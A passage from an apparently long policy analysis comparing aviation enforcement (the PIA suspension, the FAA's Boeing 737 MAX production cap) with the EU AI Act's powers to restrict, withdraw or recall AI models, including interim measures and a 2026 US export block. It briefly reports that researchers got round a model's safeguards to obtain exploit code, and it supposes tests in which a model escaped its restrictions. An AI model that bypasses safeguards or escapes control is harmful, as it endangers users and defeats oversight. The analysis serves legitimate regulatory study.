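| 12 January | AI Act | The Commission requests the risk assessment | Assumption |
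| 9 February | Aviation | The airline submits its analysis and plan | Assumption |
| 9 February | AI Act | The provider supplies the assessment | Assumption; the Commission sets the deadline |
| 23 February | Aviation | The authority accepts the plan | Assumption |
| 23 February | AI Act | The AI Office starts a structured dialogue | Assumption; the step is optional |
| 12 April | Aviation | The first period ends and, without an extension, the finding becomes level 1 | Law: three months at most |
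| 1 June | AI Act | The Commission makes the provider's commitments binding | Assumption |
| 31 August | AI Act | The provider misses the date in its commitments | Assumption |
| 5 October | AI Act | The Commission, having opened proceedings, sends preliminary findings | Assumption |
| 26 October | AI Act | The provider's time to reply ends | Law: at least 21 days |

The authority could extend the airline's correction period, for example to 12 July, on the basis of the agreed plan. Otherwise, it must restrict the airline's activities in April. The provider's reply is due more than nine months after the first letter, and the model may have been on the market throughout that time. The Commission must then still decide whether to impose a fine.

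The provider would also need to word its commitments carefully, because Article 93(3) covers measures that mitigate a systemic risk. A new assessment alone may not qualify, since it identifies risks without reducing them. The Commission could ask the provider to combine the assessment with a practical safeguard, such as limits on what the model may do without human approval. If the provider offered no commitments, the Commission would have to evaluate the model before it could request mitigation, which could add months.

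The Commission could also move much faster than in this example. If it skipped the dialogue and sent preliminary findings on 23 February, the provider's time to reply could end on 16 March, almost four weeks before the airline's deadline. The Commission could then fine the provider by April, although the fine would not by itself correct the risk assessment.

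## Limiting, suspending or revoking an aviation certificate

An aviation authority can let an airline operate as usual while it corrects a level 2 finding. After a level 1 finding, which is more serious, the authority must immediately stop or restrict the airline's activities, but the law lets it decide how far to go. The results vary widely. EASA barred Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) from flying to the EU for more than four years. After a serious accident in the United States, the FAA let Boeing keep building its best-selling aircraft but capped production at 38 a month.

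### What a level 1 finding requires

In the UK CAA's version of ARO.GEN.350, the airline rule, the authority must first take "immediate and appropriate action to prohibit or limit activities". If appropriate, it must then limit, suspend or revoke the certificate, in whole or in part, depending on the extent of the finding. The measure lasts until the organisation has corrected the breach.

Only the first step is compulsory in every case. If an inspector finds that an airline is flying an aircraft with a dangerous defect, the authority must ground that aircraft immediately. It may leave the certificate unchanged if the airline repairs the defect and the rest of the fleet is sound. If the airline's whole maintenance system has failed, grounding one aircraft achieves little, and the authority has good reason to suspend the certificate.

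An airline whose certificate is suspended can recover it by showing that it has corrected the breach. If the certificate is revoked, the airline must apply for a new one and prove its compliance from the beginning.

Airlines from outside the EU fly on certificates from their own countries, but for commercial flights to, from or within the EU they also need a third-country operator authorisation from EASA. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 452/2014* (2014) requires EASA to limit or suspend this authorisation after a level 1 finding, or if there is verifiable evidence that the airline's home state cannot oversee it to international standards. If the problem is still uncorrected 12 months after a suspension, EASA may revoke the authorisation, and it may then wait nine months before it starts to process a new application.

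The word "must" still leaves EASA some flexibility. In April 2025, EASA audited TAAG Angola Airlines and recorded fifteen level 2 findings, which together amounted to a level 1 finding. On 30 April, it told the airline that it intended to suspend the authorisation, and asked for immediate mitigation and corrective action by 14 May. EASA accepted TAAG's plan and ended the suspension process on 23 June, so the airline kept its authorisation, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025).

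Air Tanzania had a similar record but a worse outcome. It was applying for its first authorisation when EASA issued a level 1 finding and sixteen level 2 findings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3137* (2024) records that many of the root causes in the airline's corrective action plan merely repeated the findings. EASA rejected the application in April 2024, and the European Commission banned the airline from the EU that December. The quality of the plan seems to have mattered more than the number of findings.

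### Partial limits

The authority can limit a certificate so that it excludes only the dangerous operations. In the earlier example of the airline that overlooked downdraughts at a mountain airport, the authority could prohibit flights to that airport and leave every other route open. It can also withdraw a specific approval, which an airline needs for certain demanding operations. An airline that loses its approval to land in very poor visibility, for example, can still fly in ordinary weather.

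Some limits restrict which types of aircraft an airline may use. Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo may fly to the EU only with specific types, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026).

An authority can also stop an airline from growing. If EASA suspects that a foreign airline's safety has fallen below international standards, it must place the airline under intensified surveillance and may temporarily limit it to its current fleet or range of flights. This doesn't require a level 1 finding. The airline keeps its existing revenue but cannot add aircraft or routes until EASA is satisfied, so a growing company loses far more than a stagnant one.

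Limiting a certificate works only if the authority can separate the dangerous part of the operation from the safe part and check that the company stays within the limit. A faulty aircraft type is easy to separate, but if the authority cannot trust an airline's pilot licences, it has no obvious way of deciding which flights are safe.

### Appeals and enforcement in the air

An airline can challenge these decisions. It has two months to appeal an EASA suspension in writing and must pay a fee. If a national authority issued its certificate, it appeals under that country's law. The airline may still have to stop flying in the meantime. EASA's suspension of PIA took effect on the day EASA notified the airline.

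Someone has to enforce a suspension. Eurocontrol, which manages Europe's air traffic network, checks flight plans before departure and flags blacklisted operators. OPSGROUP, a network of flight operations staff, reported that since 2018 Eurocontrol's system has also checked whether foreign operators hold EASA's authorisation and alerted air traffic controllers when they don't.

The alert does not automatically turn the aircraft away. According to FlightGlobal's account of an earlier version of the system, national authorities can respond by imposing restrictions, or by inspecting or grounding the aircraft after it arrives. An airline that ignored its suspension would therefore risk having an aircraft stranded at a foreign airport. It might also lose its insurance, since aviation policies commonly require the airline to comply with the authority's orders.

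A large airline can also hardly run a banned service in secret, because each flight needs a flight plan, a runway, fuel, ground staff and ticketed passengers. Regularly defying a ban would involve dozens of other organisations, each with its own reasons to refuse.

### Pakistan International Airlines

On 22 May 2020, a Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) aircraft crashed into a residential area near Karachi airport and killed 97 people. A month later, Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that more than 260 of the country's 860 pilot licences were fraudulent. PIA grounded more than a hundred pilots, but the pilots and their union disputed the government's list.

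EASA wrote to PIA on 26 June that it intended to suspend the airline's authorisation. It received PIA's reply on 28 June, considered it insufficient and suspended the authorisation on 30 June, according to Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that reported the contents of the letter. PIA had about two days to defend itself, compared with at least 21 days for an AI provider facing a fine. After Pakistan's foreign secretary contacted the European authorities, PIA could keep flying until 3 July.

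EASA gave two grounds:

- PIA could not demonstrate that it had effectively implemented every element of a safety management system, as international standards require.
- The fraudulent licences made EASA doubt that Pakistan was able to certify and oversee its airlines.

The safety management ground was probably an old level 2 finding that EASA had raised to level 1. Its reference number contains the year 2017, which suggests it had been open for about three years. EASA's notice of 26 June also cited the provision on level 1 findings. A missed deadline would explain the higher grade. This is an inference, because the letter, as Dawn reported it, does not include the finding's history.

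The ground concerning Pakistan's oversight was enough on its own. PIA could improve its procedures, but only the Pakistan Civil Aviation Authority could fix the licensing system. PIA offered to use only flight crew and engineers who did not hold Pakistani licences. EASA replied that this did not fully remove its concerns about the authority (Ahmed, 2021, *CAA negligence costs PIA over Rs19 billion*).

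PIA first announced an appeal, but a later headline from ARY News said that it would not file one.

#### A suspension without an end date

EASA first suspended the authorisation for six months, then extended the suspension by three. The rules of the time, which survive in the United Kingdom's version of *Commission Regulation (EU) No 452/2014* (2014), then required EASA to revoke the authorisation. In a letter that Ahmed quotes, EASA acknowledged that it "should now revoke" the authorisation but chose to extend the suspension indefinitely. It cited its continuing talks with Pakistan, pandemic travel restrictions and a forthcoming audit by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency.

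EASA was probably right not to make PIA start again while the auditors could not travel. Still, a large authority set aside a clear legal duty when the result seemed unreasonable. The Commission amended the rule in December 2022, partly to clarify how suspension and revocation work, according to a recital on EUR-Lex. The amended rule sets no maximum length for a suspension and no longer requires EASA to revoke an authorisation merely because time has run out.

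#### What Pakistan had to show

ICAO audited Pakistan at the end of 2021 and withdrew its warning about the country's licensing of personnel. EASA's director called this an important step but kept the suspension while European officials continued their own consultations, according to Aviación al Día's *EU retains ban on Pakistan Airlines flight* (2022).

EASA wanted verifiable evidence that the Pakistani authority had corrected its deficiencies and could oversee its airlines effectively, and that the airlines had dealt with all findings against them. When European experts visited in November 2023, the authority still had too few flight operations inspectors. It then recruited staff, secured a training budget and took measures against conflicts of interest between inspectors and airlines.

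In September 2024, experts from the European Commission, EASA and member states reviewed the authority's corrective action plan. They spent a second day on remote spot checks of subjects including pilot licensing, airworthiness and flight operations. They also checked the latest certificate inspections of PIA and found no major flaws. However, the Commission noted that the authority still needed to get better at identifying findings and categorising them correctly.

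EASA lifted the suspension on 29 November 2024. A spokesperson said the agency had "re-established sufficient confidence" in the authority's oversight, according to Reuters' *EU safety agency lifts ban on PIA after four years* (2024). PIA resumed flights in January 2025 with a full aircraft from Islamabad to Paris.

#### The cost to the airline

Estimates of PIA's losses differ widely. A source at the airline told Ahmed that the ban cost 2.2 billion rupees a month. Much of this loss came from the British market, since 46 of PIA's 58 weekly flights to Europe had gone to Britain. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Updated information on Pakistan International Airlines* explains that the law required the UK regulator to suspend PIA once EASA had done so. The regulator later allowed PIA to serve Birmingham and Manchester with aircraft chartered from Hi Fly, an EU airline.

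The aviation minister gave parliament a much lower early figure, a fall of 280 million rupees in PIA's receipts from EU flights in July and August 2020. The minister counted receipts from flights to Britain separately.

Officials later put the lost revenue at nearly $150 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *State-run Pakistan International Airlines resumes direct flights to Europe*. Over four and a half years, that comes to about $675 million. At roughly 160 rupees to the dollar, the monthly figure from PIA's source equals about $165 million a year, which is consistent with the officials' figure. In The News' *EASA authorisation a lifeline for struggling airline*, an analyst estimated the total at at least $1 billion, including indirect costs.

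Lost revenue overstates lost profit, because an airline that does not fly saves fuel and landing fees, and the pandemic would have emptied many of these flights anyway. PIA still had a strong reason to want the suspension lifted from the first day, but that took more than four years, because even a costly sanction works slowly when the company cannot make the correction alone.

### The cap on Boeing's 737 MAX

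On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The aircraft was almost new, so the FAA turned its attention to how Boeing had built it. The FAA let the factory stay open but limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month so that Boeing would put safety and quality before speed.

The cap was a limit on growth. Boeing could keep its workforce and suppliers busy and continue to deliver aircraft, but could not raise output until it had persuaded the FAA that its factories were ready. According to the industry analysts at AirInsight, Boeing and the FAA agreed on six quality measures, which they reviewed monthly and used to decide on production increases.

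Yamat and Funk (2025) reported that the FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines. In May 2026, it approved 47. Boeing had tested its production system at that rate before the final review, according to AviationPros' *FAA approves Boeing's next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says*. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026) reported in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* that by July the company was already studying further increases. Boeing now aims for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

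The FAA's limit is no longer the main obstacle to 737 MAX production. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, blamed slow wing production for the company's difficulty in holding a steady rate of 47 aircraft a month.

The FAA also imposed a narrower restriction on Boeing. After two fatal 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, it took away the company's authority to carry out the final safety inspections on these aircraft itself. It restored part of that authority in September 2025. A regulator can thus withdraw a company's right to check its own work while letting the work continue.

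### What the cap and the fine cost Boeing

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for safety breaches between September 2023 and February 2024, a period that includes the door-plug accident. Comparing the fine with the cost of the production cap requires estimating how many aircraft Boeing would have built without the cap.

For more than a year, the FAA's cap of 38 aircraft a month probably did not reduce Boeing's 737 Max production, because the company's own difficulties kept output below that limit. Boeing reached 38 a month only in the second quarter of 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025). The cap could have directly reduced production only between that quarter and mid-October 2025, about five months.

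The estimates below assume that Boeing receives $55 million for each aircraft after discounts, and that its cost of capital is 8% a year. They also assume that Boeing sells the affected aircraft a year late instead of losing the orders, which is reasonable because customers have few alternatives. Customers had more than 6,200 Boeing commercial aircraft on order in April 2026, and a new buyer of a 737 MAX would have to wait until the 2030s.

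| Assumed effect of the cap | Aircraft delayed | Sales delayed | Cost of the delay | Compared with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because Boeing needed the five months to stabilise production | 0 | $0 | $0 | Less than the fine |
| Boeing would have built 42 a month instead of 38 | 4 × 5 = 20 | $1.1 billion | $88 million | 28 times |
| The increase to 47 also came five months late | 20 + (5 × 5) = 45 | $2.5 billion | $198 million | 64 times |

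The middle estimate may be too high. In July 2025, Boeing said only that it would eventually ask for permission to build more, so it may not have been ready to build 42 a month until later. If the cap limited production for only two months, it delayed eight aircraft and cost Boeing about $35 million, or 11 times the fine.

The cap also affected Boeing's income less immediately than its production, because airlines pay most of the price on delivery. Boeing delivered 121 of these aircraft in the third quarter of 2025, according to American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX Rate Increase*. That is about 40 a month, slightly more than the cap, presumably because Boeing had built some of them earlier.

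The comparison doesn't depend much on these details. On the same assumptions, delaying a single aircraft by a year costs Boeing $4.4 million, more than the fine, so the cap was the heavier sanction if it delayed even one aircraft that long.

Boeing could pay a $3.1 million fine without changing anything in its factories, but under the production limit it could build more aircraft only by meeting the quality measures. The company had once hoped to build 57 aircraft a month at its main 737 factory, but Ortberg said in May 2026 that it could not do so with its current safety and quality processes. This suggests that Boeing now builds the aircraft differently, though the evidence is the company's own account.

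### Foreign airlines and large domestic companies

Critics often say that authorities suspend small or foreign operators and spare large domestic ones. The two cases seem to support this. EASA stopped a foreign airline that had only 12 weekly flights to European countries other than Britain, while the FAA let one of America's largest manufacturers keep working. US auditors also found that the FAA had let an airline fly non-compliant aircraft for nearly two years, which fits the same pattern.

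European law is stricter with foreign airlines in several respects. A foreign airline receives a level 1 finding if it refuses access after one written request rather than two. It also automatically receives one if it makes a change without the required approval, which is not on the corresponding list for EU airlines. After a level 1 finding, EASA must act on a foreign airline's authorisation itself, while an EU airline's authority may decide that restricting the airline's activities is enough. The rules are more lenient with foreign airlines on one point, since they do not limit the first correction period for a level 2 finding to three months.

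This difference is defensible. EASA does not oversee foreign airlines from day to day and relies on their home authorities. When a home authority fails, EASA has nobody on the spot to check that the airline is obeying a partial limit. The FAA had inspectors inside Boeing's factories who could check that the company kept to a limit. The danger at Boeing was also connected with the pace of work, whereas reducing PIA's flights would not have solved the problem of pilots whose licences were not genuine.

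Other cases count against the simple form of this criticism. TAAG, a foreign airline, avoided suspension by producing an acceptable plan. Authorities also grounded the 737 MAX, the most important product of a very large company, for nearly two years. However, the grounding came only after two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, had killed 346 people, and the FAA was slower to act than many foreign regulators.

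Size probably protects a company indirectly, because stopping a large company's work can harm many others. PIA's passengers could travel to Europe with other airlines, so the suspension did Europeans little harm. If the FAA had stopped 737 production altogether, airlines around the world would have waited even longer for aircraft, and thousands of suppliers would have lost work. An authority can weigh such harm in good faith and still treat the largest companies most leniently.

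The public record does not show how often European authorities limit, suspend or revoke certificates. The Commission publishes the names of the 154 airlines banned in the EU. Of these, 126 are listed because their national authorities oversee them poorly, 22 come from Russia, and only six are listed for their own serious deficiencies. For EU airlines, the Commission's regulations of 2024 and 2025 state only that authorities took "certain corrective and enforcement measures". They do not name the airlines or say how many there were, how large they were or whether any lost a certificate. Until authorities publish at least those figures, competitors and passengers cannot check whether authorities treat EU airlines equally.

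## Restricting, withdrawing or recalling an AI model

When an aviation authority suspends an airline's certificate, the airline loses its permission to fly, and airports and air traffic controllers can act on the suspension. The European Commission's closest power over a general-purpose AI model is in Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act, under which it may request a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where "necessary and appropriate". In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could do so "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

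### What the three measures mean

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. This supply continues after the model's first release, so the Commission can act against the model years later.

The Act does not define "restrict". The word could cover limiting a model to certain customers, such as approved security researchers, or removing one function, such as the ability to operate other computers without human approval.

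Withdrawal and recall have definitions, but only for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot:

- **Withdrawal** is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain off the market.
- **Recall** is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it.

Withdrawing a toaster means removing it from shops, while recalling it means collecting it from people's homes. For a model, withdrawal would most naturally mean that the provider stops supplying it to new EU customers, including through other companies' cloud services. Recall would mean also cutting off existing customers and disabling any copies they hold.

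The definition of recall mentions only deployers, a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If that definition applied literally to models, a hobbyist could keep a copy that a company had to give up. But the definition covers only systems, so the Commission could avoid this result by giving "recall the model" its ordinary meaning.

It is unclear when an updated model counts as a different one. If the Commission asks a provider to withdraw version 5, the provider might release version 5.1 a week later with small changes. The Commission would need to word its request to cover every version built on the same underlying model.

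### Hosted models and published weights

A provider's options for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model depend mainly on who holds the model's weights. A hosted model runs on computers that the provider controls or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. Other providers deliver the weights to particular customers, or publish them for anyone to download.

| Measure | Hosted model | Weights delivered to known customers | Published weights |
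|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new supply | Close access to new EU customers | Stop deliveries | Delete the provider's own download page; copies elsewhere remain |
| Halt a new version | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible before publication |
| Disable existing use | Cut off access | Demand deletion, if the contract allows it, and check | Not feasible |
| Add a safeguard | Install it centrally | Send an update for customers to install | Publish a safer version; users can keep the old one |

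A provider can switch off a hosted model within hours. In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Switching off a model for only some customers is harder than switching it off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US order concerned foreign nationals, and that Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An EU restriction would depend mostly on location, which a provider can estimate from a customer's billing address and internet connection. Some individuals would get around the restriction with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear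 to come from another country. Companies with offices and contracts in the EU would find that harder to justify.

A sudden shutdown also affects businesses that may not know they depend on the model. After the US order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether internal tools, autonomous agents or automatic routing still sent requests to the two models, which sometimes appear under other names (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Unless the danger is immediate, the Commission could reduce this harm by first asking the provider to stop new sales and giving existing customers a few weeks to switch.

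A provider cannot fully recall a model once it has published the weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without contacting the provider and can pass copies to others. The provider can ask websites to delete their copies, but it cannot disable the ones on people's own computers.

EU law already takes account of this difference elsewhere. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, includes a recital on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The recital singles out providers that keep effective control over a system, for instance through a web interface. It also provides that when people get around a system's safeguards, the corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, including as open source. By the same reasoning, the Commission should not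 fine a provider for failing to recall copies it cannot reach, especially as a fine requires intent or negligence. The Commission could still fine the provider for publishing the weights without an adequate risk assessment.

For an open-weight model, a market measure therefore works best before publication, but the Commission's power is least certain then. A developer could argue that it is not yet a provider, because it has not placed the model on the market, and that the Act excludes models still in research or development. The Commission could reply that providers may have to notify it of a systemic-risk model during training.

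### A request backed by a fine

Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Recital 164 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, describes such requests as a way to enforce the provider's obligations, so a request is more than an invitation. But the Act doesn't give the Commission the means to carry out the measure on its own. If the provider refuses, the stated penalty is a fine under Article 101(1)(c).

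The power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled is the strongest measure in the Act, but its main weakness is that it depends on a weaker one, the fine. A provider that expects to earn more from the model than it would pay in fines has a financial reason to refuse. The model can stay on sale until the Commission has decided on the fine, and it remains available after the provider has paid unless the provider removes it. The Commission could repeat the request and seek another fine, but that would take more time.

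Like an airline, a model provider depends on other businesses, including data centres, cloud companies and payment firms. Some of them could stop a model as effectively as an airport can stop an aircraft. However, Article 93 applies only to providers, and no EU body alerts these companies to a withdrawn model the way Eurocontrol alerts air traffic controllers to an unauthorised airline.

The weakness may matter little with large, established providers. Their European business customers would be reluctant to use a model that the Commission had asked the provider to withdraw, and they will need to deal with the AI Office again over their next model. They also sometimes comply with informal requests. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers at the US government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's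 Fable 5* (2026). A small provider outside Europe, with no assets and little business in the EU, is much more likely to refuse, and the Commission may never collect the fine.

### Interim measures

The Commission gave itself a more forceful power in its implementing regulation of July 2026. Under Article 5(3), it may "order" interim measures against a provider, including one that prevents a model from being made available on the market. There are four conditions:

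- The Commission has not yet opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.
- The matter is urgent because there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.
- There is a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence available at first sight points to one.
- The Commission adopts a formal decision.

Suppose the AI Office learns that a provider will publish the weights of a powerful model next week, and that the provider's risk assessment omits loss of control. The omission is prima facie evidence that the provider has infringed Article 55, and the matter is urgent because publication would be irreversible. The Commission would still have to show a risk of serious damage, for example by citing tests in which an earlier version escaped its restrictions. If the assessment were complete, Article 5(3) would not apply even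 if the model still looked dangerous, because there would be no infringement.

An aviation authority that makes a level 1 finding must immediately prohibit or limit activities, whereas the Commission may decide not to act. The authority must have established a breach, while the Commission needs only initial evidence of one. But the authority doesn't need separate proof of urgency, so shutting out inspectors can be enough on its own. A provider that refuses access to its model has probably infringed the Act, but the Commission can order an interim measure only if it can also point to a risk of serious damage.

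The aviation measure lasts until the airline corrects the breach. Article 5(3) sets no duration and contains no rule on what happens to an interim measure once proceedings open. On a literal reading, the Commission could not order a new one after that point, even if it discovered a more serious danger during the proceedings.

The penalty for ignoring an interim order is also unclear. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but an interim order is issued under the implementing regulation. Unless a court treated the two as equivalent, the Commission could fine the provider only for the original infringement. The Commission would be safer sending a request under Article 93(1)(c) on the same day as the interim order, because refusing that request would clearly be grounds for a fine.

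### Whether the Commission could create this power

The European Commission based its implementing regulation on two provisions of the AI Act, neither of which refers to interim measures. Article 92(6) covers the arrangements for evaluating models, including the use of independent experts. Article 101(6) covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine.

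The implementing regulation does little to fill the gap. Its article on scope repeats those two subjects. Its recitals discuss model access, hearings, confidential files and time limits, but on measures they mention only the Commission's ability to "request measures" before proceedings begin. The March 2026 draft already contained the power, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). After the public consultation, the Commission lengthened the minimum time for a provider's reply from 14 to 21 days and kept the interim measures.

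A provider could make a strong case against interim measures that rest only on an implementing act. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it, and a power to bar a model from the EU market seems to be more than a detail. In competition law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's legislators put the Commission's power to order interim measures in the main law.

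The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care*, a competition case from 1980. The law at the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court accepted that the Commission could order them because its final decision might otherwise come too late to be effective. The Commission could make the same argument about a dangerous model, especially if the provider is about to publish the weights.

The competition law applied in *Camera Care* allowed the Commission to order a company to end an infringement. Later, in *Ford* (1984), the Court annulled interim measures that went beyond what the final decision could have required. Proceedings under Article 101 of the AI Act can end only in a fine, and Article 93 allows the Commission only to make a request. An interim order to keep a model off the market would therefore go further than any final decision the Commission could make, so *Camera Care*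 is a weak basis for one.

A court could well annul such an order, but perhaps not quickly. A challenge before the EU courts does not automatically suspend a decision, so the provider would have to request that separately. The order could keep a model off the market for months before a court ruled on its legality. A cautious Commission might still avoid using this power against a large provider, because it would lose the power altogether if it lost the first case.

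### The right to be heard

A provider has a right to respond before the Commission asks it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products after they reach the market. Article 18 requires an authority to state its exact grounds, tell the company how it can appeal and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, compared with the two days that EASA gave Pakistan International Airlines.

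In urgent cases, the authority may act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and then promptly review the measure. Article 18 describes these cases in almost the same words as Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, including the odd phrase "health, safety requirements, or other grounds". The drafters probably had this exception in mind and intended interim measures to take effect before the provider replied. Article 5(3) has no rules on hearings, so the provider's right to a prompt review would depend on Article 94.

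### Stronger powers over a provider's own products

The Commission has better means of enforcement when a provider builds a product, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, from its own model. Since July 2026, the AI Office has been solely responsible for supervising most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. The Commission's text of *Article 75* lists some exceptions, including systems used in critical infrastructure, by financial institutions and in the courts.

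For these products, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, which is a national body that checks products on sale. It can:

- order the withdrawal or recall of a product if the company fails to correct a breach;
- impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until the company complies, under *Article 75c*;
- require internet companies to restrict access to a website if there is a serious risk, no other effective remedy exists and the site's owner has refused to remove the content concerned.

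The last power comes from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. It is the closest EU equivalent to grounding an aircraft at the airport, because it works without the provider's cooperation. The AI Office must notify a country's national authority before restricting, withdrawing or recalling a product there.

These powers have two limits. First, they apply to products, not to the model itself. A provider could close its chatbot in the EU and still sell direct access to the model. Other companies' products built on the model, most of which are supervised by national authorities, would also remain available.

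Second, the provider must have broken a rule for AI systems. Failing to assess systemic risk adequately would not be enough, because that duty applies to models. The rules for systems already ban certain practices and require some transparency, but most duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have also covered systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, under the European Parliament and Council's July amendments. The AI Office could therefore use the stronger powers against a chatbot that lacks reasonable safeguards against producing such images, but it could not use them merely because the provider had failed to assess whether the model could escape human control.

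The same July amendments did not change Article 93. They gave the AI Office the power to issue binding orders and impose daily penalties over a provider's chatbot, but the Commission can still only make requests and impose fines over the model behind it.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Regulators have used other laws to stop access to AI products. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies whether or not a company holds a licence.

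The Garante gave four main grounds. OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, and there appeared to be no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. Finally, the service was meant for users aged 13 and over but had no age check. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

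OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy because it could hardly run a chatbot for Italians without processing their data, although the order did not require it to withdraw a model. On 11 April, the Garante listed the changes it wanted and set 30 April as the deadline for most of them. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it. By then it had published clearer information about its use of personal data, given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age declaration for Italian users.

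This sequence resembles the treatment of a level 1 finding in aviation. The Garante first stopped the activity, then specified what OpenAI had to correct, and the service returned after most of the corrections were made. The Garante also had to accept a promise on age verification, the hardest item. A simple declaration does not verify a user's age, and OpenAI was to develop a proper system later.

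In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches that included training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, and appealed. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. The temporary order had led OpenAI to change the product within a month, but the fine came about 20 months after the service returned.

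### The US block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both products use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter prohibiting it from giving any foreign national access to either product without an export licence. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

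Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the export rules made under it. The restrictions had no end date, and a breach could lead to criminal and civil penalties (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*). An "is informed" letter of this kind allows the department to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Greenberg Traurig described the letter as the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier AI model.

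The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter.

On 26 June, the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to what Lutnick called "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

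By then, Anthropic had trained an additional classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. The company reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It is uncertain how much these changes influenced the decision, since industry was also pressuring the department.

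The legal basis was doubtful here too. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that a user who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights or source code. Export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope, so access to a hosted model may not be an export. The department could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

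Anthropic had a stronger reason to obey at once than a provider would have under Article 93. Ignoring the US letter could have led to criminal charges, whereas ignoring a Commission request can lead only to a fine. The letter also meant that from the evening of 12 June Anthropic needed a licence to offer the models to foreign customers, which it had not needed on 9 June. The Commission cannot impose such a requirement, so after an Article 93 request the provider still has to decide whether to take the model off the market.

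## Setting a fine large enough to matter

A provider that ignores a Commission request can be fined, but the fine deters it only if it expects to pay more than it gains from the breach. For most large companies, Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of annual turnover, or about eleven days' revenue.

### The ceiling

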